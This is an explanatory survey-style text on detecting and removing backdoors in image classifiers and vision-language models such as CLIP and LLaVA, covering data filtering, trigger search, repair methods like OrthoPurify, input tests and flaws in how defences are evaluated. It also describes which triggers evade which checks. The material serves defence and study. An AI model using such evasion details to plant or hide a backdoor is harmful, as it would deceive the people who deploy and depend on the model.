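This is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because these papers didn't search accident reports or companies' security records. An attack could also be hard to recognise, since a fallen traffic cone near a crash looks like ordinary debris and ultraviolet ink becomes invisible when the attacker turns off the lamp. To confirm a backdoor, an investigator would need the exact model that was running and the camera's recording, and would have to show that the trigger caused the error.

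## What checks at each stage can and cannot show

The right check for a backdoor depends on whether the assessor can reach the training images, the training run, the finished model or the device that runs it. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) sorts defences for image classifiers into the same five stages as Baoyuan Wu's survey of attacks. Wu, Zhu and colleagues published a journal version in September 2025. Abbasi and colleagues cover more kinds of vision model and sort defences by the same properties they use for attacks, which helps a reader find defences against a particular kind of trigger.

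An assessor could work through the checks in this order:

| Check | What the assessor needs | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Origin and filtering of the data | The training images and labels | Tampering with the training code or the finished model |
| Controlled training | Control of the training run | Backdoors in a downloaded model; later tampering |
| Search of the delivered model | The parameters and some clean images | Kinds of trigger the search doesn't cover |
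| Repair | The parameters and some clean data | Whether an untested trigger still works |
| Integrity check on stored weights | A trusted record of the parameters | Backdoors that were there when someone made the record |
| Monitoring of inputs | Each image before the model acts on it | Triggers that don't behave as the test expects |

Few assessors can do all six checks, and a company that buys a finished model usually has to start at the third. The project website for *Adversarial Machine Learning* warns that defences at a single stage are not enough against attacks that span several stages.

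### Filtering the training data

Checking who supplied the images and whether their hashes match takes little effort, so it makes sense to do that first. Filtering methods then search for poisoned images that pass those checks.

Activation clustering relies on the idea that a network reaches the same label in different ways for clean and poisoned images. Suppose the images labelled "speed limit" include real speed-limit signs and some stop signs with a yellow square. A network trained on them recognises the real signs by their numbers and the others by the square. The method has five steps:

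1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Run each training image through it and record the activations, the values that its internal units produce.
3. Compress each image's activations to a few numbers.
4. Split the images of each class into the two groups that fit the numbers best.
5. Measure how clearly the groups separate, and treat a small, tight group as suspect.

Spectral filtering uses the same activations but gives each image a score. If $h_i$ is the list of activations for image $i$, $\bar h$ is the average for its class and $v$ is the direction in which the class varies most, the score is

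$$s_i = \big((h_i - \bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender removes the images with the highest scores and trains again.

Both methods assume that poisoned images stand out from the rest of their class. But clean images can also form separate groups within a class, for example when it contains both day and night photographs. The defender also has to decide how many images to remove without knowing how many the attacker altered. Clean-label attacks are harder to find because their images can resemble the target class both to the eye and in the network's activations. Abbasi and colleagues recommend detecting them with methods such as Deep k-NN, which checks whether an image's nearest neighbours inside the network have the same label.

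Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested 15 defences against five attacks on three datasets. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the average attack success rate after spectral filtering rose from 41.4% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% to 95.3% at a rate of 20%, where the backdoor still worked almost fully. Some of that rise probably reflects stronger attacks rather than worse filtering. Spectral filtering also did little against triggers that were real objects worn on the face.

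### Training on data that may be poisoned

Someone who controls training can try to stop the network from learning the backdoor. Anti-Backdoor Learning relies on triggers often being easier to learn than the real task. Early in training, it sets aside the examples with the lowest loss. Later, it trains the network to unlearn the link between those examples and their labels.

This fails if the poisoned examples are no easier to learn than the clean ones. Abbasi and colleagues also warn that very low poisoning rates and triggers that differ from image to image can get past such methods. Differential privacy instead limits how much any one example can change the network. It protects best against a few influential examples, but it can reduce accuracy on clean images.

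Trap and Replace draws the backdoor into a small part of the network, then discards that part and trains a new one on a small clean dataset. In Abad and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tests, it cut the average attack success rate to about 7% on DenseNet-121, with about 63% accuracy on clean images. On a vision transformer, the success rate was still about 51%, so a defence tested on one network design may not work on another.

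### Searching a delivered model for a trigger

Neural Cleanse looks for a trigger in a trained classifier without using the training data. For each possible label, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to almost any image. Making the model label every road sign "speed limit" should normally take a large patch. If a tiny one is enough, the model may have a backdoor.

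For label $t$, the search is roughly

$$\min_{m,\,r}\; \operatorname{avg}_{x}\, L\big(f((1-m)\,x + m\,r),\, t\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

The pattern $r$ supplies the colours of the patch, and the mask $m$ determines which pixels it covers and how strongly. The first term is small when the model assigns label $t$ to the patched images. The second term penalises large patches, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty.

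In an invented example, a classifier has ten labels. The search finds a patch of 9 pixels for "speed limit" and patches of 62, 68, 70, 74, 75, 77, 80, 83 and 88 pixels for the other nine labels. The median is 74.5, so the "speed limit" patch is 65.5 pixels below it. Neural Cleanse divides this difference by a measure of how far the sizes typically lie from the median, about 8.9 here, and gets 7.4. This is above its usual cut-off of 2, so it flags the label.

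The method assumes that one small trigger works on many different images. Abbasi and colleagues say the search can fail for large or distributed triggers and for ones that change with the image. The method also takes a lot of computing, because a classifier with 1,000 labels needs 1,000 searches. A vision-language model that answers in free text has no fixed list of labels to search.

Abad and colleagues poisoned ten models and tested whether Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and BAN could detect them. The detectors found successful BadNets attacks on several network designs but missed successful attacks that used Narcissus, a clean-label method. All ten models were poisoned, so the test doesn't measure the detectors' false-alarm rate.

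A flagged label doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor, because a clean model may also have a weakness that a patch can exploit. The assessor should also test the recovered patch on new images and on an independently trained model.

### Repairing a suspect model

A buyer who suspects a backdoor may be able to remove it without retraining the model from scratch. Fine-tuning on clean images is the simplest method, but backdoors sometimes survive it. Fine-Pruning removes units that are mostly inactive on clean images, since a backdoor may use them, and then fine-tunes the remaining network.

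Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on clean data and uses it as a teacher to retrain the original. NAD was one of the better defences in Abad and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tests, with average attack success rates of 20.5% to 33.2% and clean accuracy of 61.8% to 65.1%, but it severely reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet.

**CleanCLIP.** Bansal and colleagues published this repair method for CLIP in 2023. A backdoor in CLIP ties a trigger in the picture to captions that mention the target. CleanCLIP tries to weaken the tie by making the model learn about pictures and captions separately as well as together:

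1. Take clean pictures with their captions.
2. Make an altered copy of each picture, for example by cropping it, and a slightly reworded copy of each caption.
3. Fine-tune the model so that each picture's feature vector stays close to its caption's.
4. In the same training, bring each picture's vector closer to that of its altered copy, and each caption's closer to that of its reworded copy.

The loss is the sum of the usual image-caption part and the two new parts, with a weight $\lambda$:

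$$L = L_{\text{image-caption}} + \lambda\,(L_{\text{image-image}} + L_{\text{caption-caption}})$$

Bansal and colleagues reported that CleanCLIP greatly weakened several backdoors while largely preserving ordinary performance. The defender needs image-caption pairs that she can trust, which is a problem if the only large supply is the web data that introduced the backdoor. CleanCLIP also retrains only CLIP's two encoders, so it can't remove a backdoor from the language model in a system such as LLaVA. Abbasi and colleagues describe a successor, CleanerCLIP, which generates plausible variations in meaning to break links between triggers and targets.

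**OrthoPurify**, a newer method, repairs vision-language models by editing their parameters directly. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) considers a buyer who has the original public weights, an untrusted fine-tuned version and a few clean examples. The difference between the two sets of weights contains everything the fine-tuning changed, including any backdoor.

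They found that most of this change points in the same directions as clean fine-tuning would, but a few directions are nearly at right angles to it and carry the backdoor. OrthoPurify removes those directions:

1. Subtract the original weights from the suspect ones to get the update, $\Delta W$.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original on 64 clean examples for eight steps. This is too little to train a good model, but enough to show which way clean training goes.
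3. Find the ten main directions of each update and measure the angles between the two sets.
4. Treat directions more than 50° away from the clean ones as suspect, and collect them in a matrix $D$.
5. Subtract the part of the suspect update that lies along them:

$$W_{\text{repaired}} = W_{\text{suspect}} - \Delta W\, D D^{\top}$$

As a simplified example, suppose fine-tuning moved the weights 3 units in a direction that clean training also uses and 4 units in one that it doesn't. OrthoPurify would keep the 3-unit movement and remove the 4-unit one.

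Yang and colleagues tested six attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, using captioning and question answering. The attack success rate fell to 0% in all 24 combinations. By comparison, these are the results for captioning with LLaVA:

| Attack | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-Pruning | OrthoPurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.4% | 98.4% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Blended picture | 97.9% | 93.2% | 86.9% | 0% |
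| WaNet | 98.6% | 96.3% | 52.3% | 0% |
| ISSBA (different trigger for each image) | 98.4% | 83.6% | 17.0% | 0% |
| TrojVLM | 100% | 96.1% | 3.7% | 0% |
| VLOOD | 81.6% | 28.3% | 0.8% | 0% |

The success rate did not fall to zero in every further test. When the backdoor was in the image encoder, as in BadVision, it fell from 96.9% to 6.8%. A clean model scored 2.7% on the same measure, so most of the effect had gone. The repair can also reduce quality. It lowered LLaVA's question-answering score from 70.2 to 61.4 after the VLOOD attack, though in most other cases the score changed little or improved.

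All these figures come from the method's inventors. In the main tests, the attacker's output was always the phrase "you have been hacked lol", which is easy to recognise in an answer. A backdoor that makes the model call a stop sign a speed-limit sign might be harder to separate from ordinary learning, although OrthoPurify did remove one from a CLIP image classifier.

A more basic limit is that OrthoPurify needs clean original weights, because it changes only what fine-tuning added. If the publisher had already backdoored the original model, as in one version of BadEncoder, the backdoor would be in both copies and would mostly cancel out when one is subtracted from the other. The method suits a buyer who trusts the base model but not the company that adapted it.

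Yang and colleagues also applied OrthoPurify to fine-tuned models without backdoors and found that the models largely kept their performance. A buyer could therefore use it as a precaution without first proving that a backdoor exists, but would still need to test the resulting model on their own task.

### Checking the stored weights

Searching for triggers is too slow for an owner to repeat every time the model starts. An integrity check is a simpler test of whether the parameters have changed since she accepted the model. Wu and colleagues describe two defences at deployment: making the model more tolerant of altered weights, and giving it a signature that the owner can check.

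In the simplest integrity check, the owner hashes the model's parameters at acceptance, stores the hash somewhere the attacker can't alter it, and later hashes the parameters again to compare. Flipping a single bit changes the hash, even if the model's accuracy on ordinary images stays the same.

A hash check can detect changes only in the copy of the model it covers. Hashing the model file would catch subnet replacement in that file, but not a bit flip in memory, which leaves the file unchanged. To detect a bit flip, the device has to check the parameters it has loaded and repeat the check while it is running. An attacker who can alter both the model and its recorded hash could defeat either check.

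Hashes also help when a supplier claims to have left part of a model unchanged. Yang and colleagues point out that anyone can compare a frozen image encoder with the publisher's release. But the backdoor may be in the part that the supplier did train, as with TrojVLM.

### Testing each incoming image

Input tests try to catch the trigger when someone uses it. STRIP blends an incoming image with several clean ones and checks the model's answers. An ordinary stop sign blended with pictures of other signs should produce varied and uncertain answers. If a strong trigger survives the blending, the model keeps giving the target label.

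STRIP measures this with entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many labels. For $N$ blended copies, the average is

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_i p_{n,i}\log_2 p_{n,i}$$

where $p_{n,i}$ is the probability that the model gives to label $i$ for copy $n$. If the model gives three labels probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, the entropy is about 1.57. If it gives one label 97% and another 3%, the entropy is about 0.19. The owner sets a threshold using clean images and rejects anything below it.

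STRIP relies on the trigger still working when the image is blended with others. Blending may disable an input-aware trigger, and a real object used as a trigger can fade in the blend, so the test treats the image as clean. A clean image with one very distinctive feature could cause a false alarm.

TeCo, another input test, applies common kinds of damage, such as blur, and checks whether the resulting label changes are unusually inconsistent. Februus cuts out a suspicious region and fills it in before classifying the image, so it suits stickers better than faint patterns spread over the whole picture. Scale-Up multiplies the pixel values and checks whether the label stays the same. In Abad and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tests, the average attack success rate after Scale-Up was 48.6% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and 84.3% at 20%.

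Input tests need no access to the training data, and some need only the model's outputs. But they take time for every image, which matters in a moving car, and they leave the backdoor in place. The owner also has to decide what happens after an alarm, which is harder for a car that must keep responding to the road than for a door that can stay shut until a guard arrives.

### How researchers have tested defences

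Published success rates for defences depend heavily on what researchers chose to test. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 defence papers from 2018 to 2025. They took 181 from nine leading security and AI conferences, and added the papers on STRIP and Fine-Pruning because so many others use these defences for comparison.

They read each paper and recorded the same details in a spreadsheet, including the datasets, network designs, attacks, poisoning rates, performance measures, and what the defender knew and could change. They also noted whether the test included an *adaptive attacker*, someone who knows the defence and designs the attack with it in mind. A fair evaluation has to include one, because a real attacker can read the same papers as the defender.

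The review found several weaknesses:

- **Old attacks.** BadNets and blended pictures were the most common test attacks. The newest of the five most common dates from 2021. Most tests used visible triggers and changed labels, and few used clean-label attacks.
- **Easy datasets.** About 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet.
- **Weak threat models.** About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker. Many defences also relied on extra models, clean training data or examples of the attack, which a real defender may not have.
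- **Missing costs.** Only about 5% of papers reported how long the defence took to run, and many didn't discuss what it does to a clean model.

The review is inconsistent about two of these figures. Its conclusion says that 73% of defences use *only* MNIST or CIFAR-10, but its introduction says that over 73% use them, which would include papers that also tested harder datasets. The introduction also says that researchers "almost never" test adaptive attackers, which doesn't fit the review's count of 58%.

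Abad and colleagues' experiments show that testing a defence on a single dataset can be misleading. On ImageNet, only Meta-Sift, which tries to pick out a clean subset of the training data, kept the attack success rate at or below about 1% while preserving useful clean accuracy (roughly 66% to 80%). On CIFAR-100, Meta-Sift left classifiers with an average clean accuracy of only 9% to 13%.

In ten repeats of one BadNets test, the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences, so a single good run is weak evidence that a defence works.

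Their own comparison may understate how well some defences work, because it used each defence's default settings on every dataset. A defender could do better by adjusting the settings, but she often wouldn't know which attack to adjust them for, so the default results are still a useful warning.

The OrthoPurify paper includes a test against an adaptive attacker, who trained the backdoor to resemble a clean update. The repair still removed every working version of the backdoor, but the angle threshold was lowered from 50° to 20° for this test. A harder test would fix the threshold before the defender knows what the attacker has done. The experiment also covered only one attack type on one model.

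### Different attacks leave different traces

The checks look in different places, so an attack that hides well from one may be obvious to another. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, measured the traces of ten attacks on image classifiers in three "spaces":

- *Input space*: how much the trigger changes the picture.
- *Feature space*: how clearly triggered images separate from clean ones inside the network.
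- *Parameter space*: how far the backdoor depends on a few unusually sensitive or influential parts of the network.

The experiments used four datasets and three network designs, with the main comparison on ResNet-18. BppAttack, which slightly reduces the number of colours in an image, left the smallest traces in the image itself. Adap-Patch, which is designed to blend in with clean images inside the network, left the smallest traces in feature space. Grond, a clean-label attack, left the smallest traces in the network's parameters.

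No attack had the smallest traces in all three spaces. Grond was the most balanced, but in its worst space it was around the 42nd percentile (lower percentiles mean smaller traces). Abad and colleagues had described Grond as stealthy in every space, which seems too generous given the new measurements.

Attacks that changed the picture less tended to leave slightly larger traces in the parameters, with an average rank correlation of −0.28 (1 means the same order and −1 the reverse). The correlation between feature and parameter traces was higher, at 0.42. An assessor who can run only two checks may therefore learn more from examining the pictures and the parameters than from applying two different filters to the same activations.

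All three checks could still miss the backdoor. The rankings only compare attacks with each other, so even the strongest trace in a space could be too weak for a practical detector to find. Tajalli and colleagues also made many of their measurements with access to the triggers and poisoned images, which a buyer wouldn't have.

A backdoor can also leave small traces because it hardly works. With 0.3% of the data poisoned, BppAttack succeeded only 4.7% of the time on Tiny-ImageNet. Tajalli and colleagues redid their rankings after excluding attacks with success rates below 60% or 80%, and the winner in each space stayed the same. However, only two versions of Adap-Patch met the 60% cutoff, and only one met the 80% cutoff.

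### What an alarm means

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose a company screens 1,000 models, of which 10 have a backdoor. Its detector catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. On average, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Clean | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
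| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Only 9.5 of the 59 flagged models have a backdoor:

$$\frac{9.5}{9.5 + 49.5} \approx 16\%$$

The company should examine the 59 models more closely rather than throw them all away or accuse their suppliers. If a second detector has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it will flag about 9.0 of the backdoored models and 2.5 of the clean ones among the 59. About 78% of the models flagged twice would then have a backdoor. Two detectors that look for the same sign will probably share many of their mistakes, so the second would add less.

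The 1% starting figure is invented, and nobody knows the true rate. If only one model in 10,000 had a backdoor, about 0.2% of the flagged models would be backdoored.

### What a negative test rules out

In the same example, a model that passes the test has about a 0.05% chance of containing a backdoor, down from 1%. This is reassuring only if the detector catches 95% of the backdoors the company might face. Researchers may have measured that rate on BadNets patches, while the attacker may have used another kind of backdoor.

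If 5 of the 10 backdoored models had triggers the detector couldn't recognise, it would flag those 5 no more often than clean models. It would then miss about 5 of the 10 on average, and a model that passed would have about a 0.5% chance of containing a backdoor, ten times the earlier figure. If the detector couldn't recognise any of the triggers, a pass would leave the chance unchanged at 1%.

A negative result from Neural Cleanse is evidence against a small patch trigger that works on most images, but much weaker evidence against a warp of the whole picture or a trigger that works only on one person's face. If STRIP flags none of a thousand camera images, the model may still have a backdoor whose trigger the attacker hasn't shown yet.

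The result also applies only to the model version the assessor tested, so the model needs a new test after fine-tuning, compression or the addition of an adapter. If the model should not have changed, an integrity check can show that the running model is still the one that passed.
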